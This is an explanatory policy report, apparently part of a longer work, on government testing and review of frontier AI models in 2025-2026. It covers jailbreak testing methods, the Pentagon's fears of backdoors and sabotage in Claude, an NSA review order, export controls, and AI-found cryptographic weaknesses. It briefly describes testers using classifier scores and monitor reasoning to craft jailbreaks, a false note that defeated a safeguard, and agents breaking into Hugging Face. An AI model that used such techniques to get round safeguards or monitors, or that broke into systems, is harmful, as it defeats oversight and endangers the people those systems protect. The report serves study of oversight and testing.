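Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. They could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then adapt it to get past increasingly strong defences. An unprotected version also helps testers judge whether a jailbreak has fully worked. If the jailbroken model gives a much vaguer answer than the unprotected one, the attack has got past the refusal without recovering the model's full abilities.

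Technical details saved the testers time. Anthropic let them see its classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether a change to an attack had helped even when the attack still failed. OpenAI let UK AISI read the written reasoning of its internal monitoring models and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute's evaluations benefited from such access.

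Real attackers don't have these advantages, and OpenAI pointed out that some of the failures would be much harder for them to find. By the end, according to the company, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried.

The testers also had a wider task than the five experts who reviewed the Clipper chip's cipher. The testers attacked whole products, including OpenAI's filter configuration, and found gaps that let harmful material through without triggering moderation. Testing the model alone would not have revealed these gaps.

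The reporting was much weaker than the testing. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) contains no findings and refers readers to the companies' posts, as does UK AISI's announcement. The posts are informative, and Anthropic admitted that a false note was enough to defeat one of its early safeguards. But the companies chose which flaws to describe, so readers can't tell how many others the testers found or how many remained.

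The government bodies could have published more themselves. In late 2024 they released joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and in September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### A line about government testing

Companies also mention government tests much more briefly in documents about their models. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, for example, lists UK AISI, CAISI and the evaluation group METR among the "independent organizations" that have helped with "additional testing and evaluation of our models".

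The line shows only that outsiders tested at least one of Anthropic's models. It omits which model they tested, whether its safeguards were on, how long they had, what they found, and whether the company changed anything. It would still be true if the testers had found a dozen serious flaws or advised against release. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT Agent is far more useful because it names the product, describes the attack and gives its success rate.

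Britain's institute was careful from the start not to certify any system as safe, but a customer who sees its name in a list like Anthropic's could easily assume it had approved the model.

### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Officials were already alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, Insurance Journal reported. NIST said it had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI plan.

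The agreements cover tests before and after release and allow work in classified environments. Developers often supplied models with reduced safeguards. Microsoft said it would help government scientists probe "unexpected behaviors" and develop shared test data. It also said it had made a similar agreement with UK AISI. Google declined to comment, and xAI did not respond to reporters.

CAISI gave no results from the more than 40 evaluations it had done and did not name the models. The yearly reports on Huawei's laboratory in Banbury had been far more open.

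Classified testing makes it harder to publish results. CAISI could release an unclassified finding if the Commerce Department allowed it, but a classified one would first have to be declassified. The NSA took more than 11 years to release an internal article about a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler.

The Pentagon was also buying these models. In the week before CAISI's announcement, it said it had reached agreements with seven AI companies, not including Anthropic, to put their technology on its classified networks.

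### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Much of what the public knows about this dispute comes from a lawsuit that forced the government to produce its internal records. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) draws on those records.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used special versions called Claude Gov. By January 2026 the department's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

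Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, so they depended on the department's willingness to obey them. The company could not see the department's requests or the risk score that Claude Gov recorded for each one.

In autumn 2025 the department asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law was written without AI's abilities in mind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to any supplier having a veto over the military.

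At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge, Rita Lin, later pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

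Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for departments such as Defense. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. Formal designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk followed on March 3.

The department argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with its operations. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model might contain backdoors. He also wrote that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations and had questioned the use of its technology in one of them.

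Anthropic replied that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to how it had used Claude in the operation.

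Hegseth had invoked two laws, which led to separate cases with opposite results:

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| First ruling | March 26: the judge blocked the designation for the time being | April 8: the appeals court refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: the judge struck the designation down | September 25: the appeals court upheld the designation, 2–1 |
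| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI. By then the government had backed away from its claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but it argued that it could no longer trust the company. Lin also blocked Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

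The majority in Washington rejected the retaliation claim and thought the designation was reasonable, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The full court had not decided by late November whether to rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will, because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

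The judges' views of the technical risk are easier to reconcile than their rulings. Anthropic can't change a copy that the military already has, but it trains each new version and could build a restriction into it. The department and its cloud providers test new versions before using them, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why that testing would not be enough. Dual EC is a reason to doubt that testing would always reveal a hidden property, but that doubt applies to every closed model the Pentagon buys, including those from the seven companies it chose.

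The department's conduct also makes its fear of sabotage hard to believe. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The NSA uses Mythos anyway

On April 7, 2026, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced that it was making Mythos Preview available for defensive cybersecurity work. It limited access to about 40 organisations, only 12 of which it named, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a wider release. Later that month, Axios reported that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos. Two unnamed sources confirmed this, and one said that other parts of the department were using it too.

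Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. But Anthropic stated in the California case that it had given government partners access to Mythos and often discussed its use with several agencies. The government submitted nothing to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

A defender of the department could reply that it still had most of its six months to phase out Anthropic's products. Searching for software flaws with a distrusted supplier's model is also less dangerous than relying on it in combat. That would be a reasonable argument for letting the NSA use Mythos, but it would also have supported a much narrower ban.

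Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model. Other organisations mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, but it was unclear whether the NSA was doing the same or attacking foreign networks. Defense One later reported trials on US military networks and assessments of rival countries' networks, which suggests an interest in both defence and attack. The report does not show that the NSA has used Mythos to break into a foreign network.

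Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests models. The institute advertises its "privileged access" to how companies develop their models and says this helps it support the companies' safety decisions. A company that gives the institute a model to test may therefore also be giving that model to an intelligence agency that wants to use it.

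American developers have a similar reason for caution. Other companies have seen how the Pentagon treated Anthropic for refusing its demands, even though Anthropic cooperates with CAISI. No public evidence suggests that the Pentagon used CAISI's findings against Anthropic, or that the dispute affected CAISI's tests. But CAISI relies on companies to volunteer their models, often without safeguards, and to explain where their defences are weak.

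## The NSA sets the threshold for government review, June to November 2026

CAISI could test a model before release, but it had no say in when the company released it. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA a central role in a new review process for models with strong hacking abilities. Taking part is voluntary. But within four weeks, before anyone had finished writing the rules for the review, the administration had used another power to take one company's best models off the market and had asked a second company to hold back its newest models.

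### How the review works

Section 3 of the order gave three bodies 60 days to set up the process: the Treasury Department, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. According to the text in the Federal Register, it works like this:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack, and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
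2. The NSA's director makes the determination. The director consults the National Cyber Director (the president's main adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Defense Department officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
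5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. Defense One and most other readers assume the director does both. The agencies must consult NIST when they design the process, but the director does not have to consult it before making a determination.

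The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to partners. If a developer plans to give partners a model on October 1, the government can have it from September 1. The order sets no date for public release, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, so press reports of a 30-day review before public release were misleading. The order also does not define a trusted partner, limit how long partners can have a model to themselves, or settle whether the government loses access after 30 days. It appears to let the developer decide when to release a model publicly, but OpenAI soon found that this decision was not entirely its own.

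The order is also vague about what the NSA may do with a model. Government access is subject to "use" and nondisclosure requirements, which the agencies were to write into a separate framework. Another section has the Treasury set up a clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to check software flaws and organise repairs. But nothing in the order requires the NSA to hand over the flaws that a model finds during a review, so the agency could presumably keep some of them secret, as it can with other flaws.

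Trump had declined to sign an earlier version in May. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, finds the signed order almost identical to a leaked draft, except that the review period fell from 90 days to 30. Just Security cites press reports that the length of the review had been a major sticking point for the industry. The companies seem to have won a shorter delay without reducing the NSA's role. The LessWrong commentary also notes that most employees of AI companies don't have security clearances, so even the people who build a model may not be able to learn how the NSA judged it.

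### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*).

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom had built the models. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes the result as "tantamount to a blanket ban". According to a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends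 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the United States was not known to have used export controls this way before.

The legal basis was doubtful. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that a model's future answers do not exist yet, and that the Commerce bureau in charge of the rules has said potential access alone is not a release. Commerce might have had a firmer basis if it could have listed the model's weights as a controlled item. A Biden administration rule would have created that category, but Trump's officials rescinded it in May 2025.

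Accounts of why the government acted differ. Anthropic says it did so after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The company called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence for the government's position. Others blamed Anthropic for sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telephone company without White House permission. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government's quarrel with Anthropic made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a company it disliked. The Amazon researchers' finding is the best-supported explanation, but it doesn't rule out the others.

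Late in June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks. Lutnick said the government had spent the time ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). He was not using the word in its usual technical sense of an AI system pursuing the goals its developers intended.

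Lutnick wrote in a letter to Anthropic that the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, according to DW, which cites a Reuters report. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* lists further commitments, including round-the-clock monitoring of reported jailbreaks and early government access to models with new abilities in security-sensitive areas.

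That last promise closely resembles what the executive order presents as optional. Anthropic had let government bodies test its models since 2024, so it may have been willing to make the promise anyway. But the company made it after the government had shut down its main product, and its competitors saw this happen.

### OpenAI's limited preview

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the models to everyone that day, but at the government's request it gave them only to a small group of trusted partners. Chief executive Sam Altman began his post about the change with the words "Bad news".

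It is unclear how much control the government had over the group. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government who was taking part, but Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as "vetted by the federal government". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the models to the public that month.

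Both companies had to satisfy officials without knowing the standard, because the framework was still more than a month from completion. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation blog post published on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement, a critic on the right wrote that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a model approved, and that the administration did not seem to know either. The cases partly support this. The government first objected to Fable 5 when it was already on sale, and the fix involved new promises from the company as well as changes to safeguards.

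### The unpublished framework

The framework is the part of the system that companies have to follow. It covers how a developer submits a model, what protections apply while the government has it, and who the trusted partners are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On August 3 the White House said it had met its deadline but would not say what the framework contained.

The order makes the benchmark classified but not the framework, so keeping the framework private was a choice. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials briefed a handful of companies the next day. They also said they would hold a public event later in the month to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry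 concerns* (2026).

What outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. They told Axios that:

- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- The models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
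- Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release, rather than early versions.

These accounts are consistent with the order's text and with one another, but they are second-hand and leave out the most important details, such as whether the NSA may use a submitted model for its own operations.

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all such models, and added that "we're going to take advantage of that". Defense One links his remarks to a national security directive from June, which told defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Kosiba said staff would always check that the agency's use of AI was legal. He did not say whether the review programme was running.

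This gives the NSA a reason to set the threshold low, since developers may feel they have to share every model above it. The agency can also buy access, as it does with other software, so the temptation may be small. But nobody outside government can see where the threshold is or check whether the agency's own needs affected it.

Calls to publish the framework continued into the autumn. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted it released. The White House had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unreleased on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still did not know. No public version seems to have appeared by early December.

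### Is it licensing?

A licensing system requires companies to get permission before they act. Formally, the United States has no such system for AI models. The order rules one out, and according to Just Security, the courts would quickly block any attempt to create one without legislation. The dispute is over whether a company could refuse to take part without facing consequences.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that several steps add up to a licensing system, though no single one created it: a secret standard, a government role in choosing who gets early access, export controls on a company that released a model without approval, and another company waiting for clearance. Adam Conner, who also wrote the list of open questions, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration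 might have done the same. He objects mainly to the lack of limits. The president could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or hold up one company's model while clearing a competitor's in which his family had invested. Conner has no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders might not find out if it did, as long as the list of partners and the reasons for choosing them are secret.

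Critics on the right mostly agree about the facts and worry more about the burden on business. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" looked set to be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that a company can't refuse the NSA's label or contest the secret test behind it (Breaking Defense). His objection is stronger for models already on sale, which the NSA can test with an ordinary account, than for unreleased models, which it can't test unless someone gives it access.

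Just Security offers a different explanation for why companies take part. The largest developers may gain from the arrangement because they helped design it and can expect the government's approval to protect their position. One law firm was already advising clients to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would press for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. If Just Security is right, the companies are willingly helping the government set the rules for who can join them, rather than reluctantly seeking its permission.

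Supporters of the order say it standardises an existing practice. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, points to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives defenders a model before the public gets it. Under the order, they say, more companies can do this, and the government learns about dangerous capabilities in time to protect hospitals, banks and utilities. The administration's defenders can also point out that the export controls rested on a separate legal power and ended once Anthropic had responded, and that OpenAI got clearance 12 days after announcing its models.

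On the evidence from that summer, the critics are right about the most capable models. Anthropic released one without waiting and could no longer offer it three days later. OpenAI then accepted a delay it did not want and waited for permission to end it. A company planning the next launch would be foolish to treat a government request as optional. But these are two cases from one month, and both came before the framework existed. The process may have become more predictable since, or requests easier to refuse, but the administration did not publish the rules that could have shown this.

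Some critics want Congress to replace the arrangement with a law. Conner would let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, provided the government disclosed the decision and companies could challenge it in court. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge so that people can see and question its decisions. Such a law might give the government more formal power over AI companies. It would also give the companies a right to object, whereas the executive order explicitly creates no rights enforceable in court.

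### Models the review does not reach

Others think the review covers too little. It excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. A practical reason for this is that although a review can delay a release, no government can get the weights back once people have downloaded them.

The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. It works only on companies that want to stay on good terms with the US government, and Chinese companies have little reason to care. A voluntary American review could not have reached them even if it had covered open models. Their exclusion is therefore less a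 reason to add open models than a reason not to rely on the review to keep dangerous hacking tools away from attackers.

Models that a company uses only internally are a more serious gap. The 30 days end on the date a developer plans to give a model to partners, so they never start for a model with no planned release. A developer may ask about a model under development, but the order doesn't require it to, and officials have asked for versions close to launch. By then staff may have been using the model for months. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* objects that outsiders would not know about harmful capabilities that companies had built or tested in-house.

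This was a current concern in August 2026 because OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and an unreleased model was involved. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework might partly close the gap, because "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff, but it could also mean government staff, since the order calls for protection against insiders while the government has a model. Either way, the limit would last at most 30 days and come at the end of development.

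### Outside assessors for the NSA's tests

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch mistakes. If the benchmark left out attacks on the controls of power stations, for example, only people with clearances could notice.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are institutions that contractors run and the government pays for, to do research that neither could easily do alone. The proposal names four:

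- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University

They would assess the evaluations, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving the cloud services it uses.

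The centres have staff with the right skills and buildings where they can handle secrets. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI companies. They are therefore more independent of developers than a commercial testing firm, which may worry about losing a client if it reports bad results.

They are much less independent of the Defense Department, since all four work under contracts with it. The federation counts their existing ties to the agencies in charge of the benchmark as an advantage. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes such centres as "dependent on federal support" and notes that each must have a long-term relationship with its sponsoring agency. This relationship is supposed to make their advice objective, because they don't have to compete for the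 next contract, but it also means they have a lot to lose by falling out with the sponsor. The NSA itself sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing. The five experts who reviewed the Clipper chip's cipher in 1993 met at one of the same institute's supercomputing centres.

The assessors would probably be good at finding technical errors, such as a badly chosen test or a threshold that half the coding assistants on the market could pass. They would be less likely to object if the NSA kept a model's discoveries for its own use, and they could not make any objection public. Centres with another sponsor would be a better choice, though their reports would still be secret. The Energy Department, for example, funds laboratories of the same type that already help to test AI models.

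The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, which would help outsiders more than its other proposal. A power company left off the list could then compare itself with those on it, and a political party would have no obvious claim to a place. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a similar approach to the threshold, in which the NSA could keep its hacking tests secret but publish a simple screen, such as an amount of computing power used in training, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. This screen would sometimes flag harmless models and miss dangerous ones, but it would give attackers little help.

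Neither proposal would show Congress how well the system works. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office. That office, under an earlier name, found the NIST memoranda that showed how the NSA blocked encryption standards in the 1980s.

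### Companies outside the framework

According to Semafor, people in the industry fear that firms left out of the briefing will not volunteer because they know too little about the rules they would be agreeing to follow. Customers also don't know what the reviewers tested.

The review may still affect what customers buy. Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that buyers might prefer closed models because the government had apparently approved them. Others thought the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer delays. Both effects are plausible, and it's too early to know which is larger. The harm to competition also bothers people who support the policy's aims. *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, accepted that the administration meant well but called secret rules for a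 few large companies "the worst of both worlds".

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publish the evaluation framework "baffling" (Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The reasons for keeping a benchmark secret don't apply to confidentiality terms, the order of steps in a review or the qualifications of a trusted partner. A dozen or so competing companies could probably learn those details anyway.

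### Allies and foreign customers

The UK AI Security Institute depends on early access to American models. The order does not mention foreign governments, and it is unclear whether they can qualify as trusted partners. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). If the institute does count as a partner, the US government has a say in whether it gets a covered model before release, and can have the model for 30 days first. If it does not count, Conner notes, the framework might prevent a developer from sharing the model with the institute.

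The export controls showed how easily the institute could lose this access. As worded, they applied to its British staff as well as to other foreigners. In July, within weeks of the controls ending, the institute tested Mythos 5 with key safeguards off. But the administration had not yet finished the framework, so the test may not show what access the institute will get to later models.

Britain could respond by relying on American results, but those may be harder to get if, as reported, CAISI has had to stop publishing them. Hickok doubts that many foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them, and their experience with the agency's cryptography gives them good reason for caution. ISO's members asked the NSA to explain its ciphers and rejected the ciphers when the answers were inadequate, whereas foreign ministries cannot ask to see the AI benchmark.

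The more immediate worry for foreign companies is that a model they depend on could stop working overnight, as Fable 5 did on June 12. American customers lost access too, but the government had aimed the order at foreigners, and only foreigners have to fear that the next one will be easier to enforce. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described the controls as a sign that decisions about who may use advanced AI were moving from open politics into national security. At the G7 summit that month, leaders talked a great deal about "tech sovereignty", meaning less reliance on American companies. Axios reported that they also knew they could not do without the best models. Their continued use of American AI is therefore poor evidence that they trust the system around it.

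Foreign buyers do have one alternative, which is to download an open-weight model that they can keep running whatever Washington decides. Many of the best open models are Chinese. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in August that he wanted American open-source AI to be the preferred choice of "planet Earth". According to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), the White House told developers the same day that the testing programme would not include open-weight models. Foreign buyers can therefore choose a closed American model, which has been through a secret review and which Washington can cut off, or an open model that the review does not cover.

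## The NSA asks AI companies to pause code-breaking research, October to December 2026

In autumn 2026, according to press reports, the NSA asked the three leading American AI companies to pause code-breaking research. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The request went further than Executive Order 14409, a published order on the release of models. No published rule covers the request, and neither the NSA nor the companies have openly confirmed it.

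### What happened, and who says so

The fullest account on the record is the joint statement of December 5 from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their researchers found the weaknesses separately, "in recent months", and the companies say they promptly told the government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so no software patch can repair them and users will have to replace the affected methods. The companies did not name the methods. They are keeping the exact dates of the discoveries secret, so outsiders can't tell how long the government knew before it warned the public.

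The statement does not mention a pause, and reports of one rely on unnamed sources. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Only one of the two dated Anthropic's pause to October. Three days before the Reuters report, *The New York Times* had reported that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (summarised in Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026). VandeHei also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

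On November 30, Anthropic released papers on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and its companion for digital signatures, ML-DSA. Either the pause did not cover this work or Anthropic had already finished it. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice that both standards use. Many people assumed that the government's warning two days later was about these papers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the secret weaknesses are unrelated to the papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

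| Date in 2026 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Companies and officials begin private talks about AI's fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption | Axios, without naming a source |
| October | Anthropic pauses its research | One unnamed source |
| November | Google's research comes almost to a standstill | Two unnamed sources |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes its lattice papers | The company |
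| December 2 | The NSA issues a notice, and also a joint statement with two other government bodies | Official |
| December 2 | Eight technology companies urge a faster move to post-quantum cryptography | The companies |
| December 3 | NIST expresses confidence in its post-quantum standards | Official |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found weaknesses | The companies |
| December 6 | Reuters reports Google's pause and the NSA's proposed rules | Two unnamed sources |

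The pause is probably real. Several news organisations reported it, OpenAI did not deny it when Reuters asked, and its chief executive defended the government's right to make such decisions. The exact dates and terms are much less certain.

### Two official statements on the same day

In its December 2 notice, the NSA told owners and operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It described the companies' discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to the text in Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*. The agency also said adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

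The NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office issued a much calmer joint statement. They said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*), but still asked industry to upgrade quickly.

The two texts agree on what to do, and they don't strictly contradict each other about the danger. The NSA's notice uses "immediately" to describe how soon people should act, while the joint statement uses "immediate" to describe how soon an attack might come. A threat can also be significant without being widespread. If an attack were very expensive to run, a foreign government might save it for a few valuable targets, many of them the military and intelligence networks the NSA's notice addressed. But someone who read only the notice would have been far more worried than someone who read only the joint statement.

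The NSA's advice looks more like a plan for a hurried migration than a response to an emergency. According to the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), its six steps begin with an inventory of the cryptography an organisation uses, which can take a large organisation months. The date may also be partly due to an existing deadline. From January 1, 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

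The statement from the eight companies, which included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, added to the alarm. It urged organisations to migrate "as soon as possible", according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing, that it was "a big deal" and that he couldn't give all the details. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply. By Saturday an official was telling reporters that "the world is not ending", according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *AI labs confirm key encryption flaws, working with Trump admin to address*.

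Their article describes Saturday's statements from the companies and the administration as coordinated. The companies also say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose. So when both say there is no immediate threat, outsiders should not count this as two independent opinions.

NIST first commented on December 3, the day after the NSA's warning. It said it had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks NIST meant the published lattice papers, which would mean it said nothing about the secret findings. He also notes that it named no vulnerable algorithm. NIST is considering retiring the older methods earlier, but people deciding what to replace first had little guidance.

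### What the weakness might be

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the Go programming language, tried to infer the weakness from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singled out. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA and the larger curve P-384 might work as a stopgap. He also thought the attack would run on ordinary computers, since AI companies had found the problem and no agency had mentioned a leap in quantum computing. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his reasoning.

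One discovery could make a smaller elliptic curve breakable and leave a larger one secure. The best published attack on a well-chosen curve takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of points on it, or 2¹²⁸ steps for a 256-bit curve. A hypothetical method that needed only the cube root would take about 2⁸⁵ steps on a 256-bit curve, which a government with purpose-built chips might conceivably manage. On a 384-bit curve it would take 2¹²⁸ steps, as many as the best published attack needs on a 256-bit curve.

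Bruce Schneier, who warned the public about Dual EC in 2007, wrote that a reliable source had told him the 256-bit curve P-256 was broken. He cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. A method that took 2¹¹⁰ steps would break the curve in their sense, even though nobody could run it.

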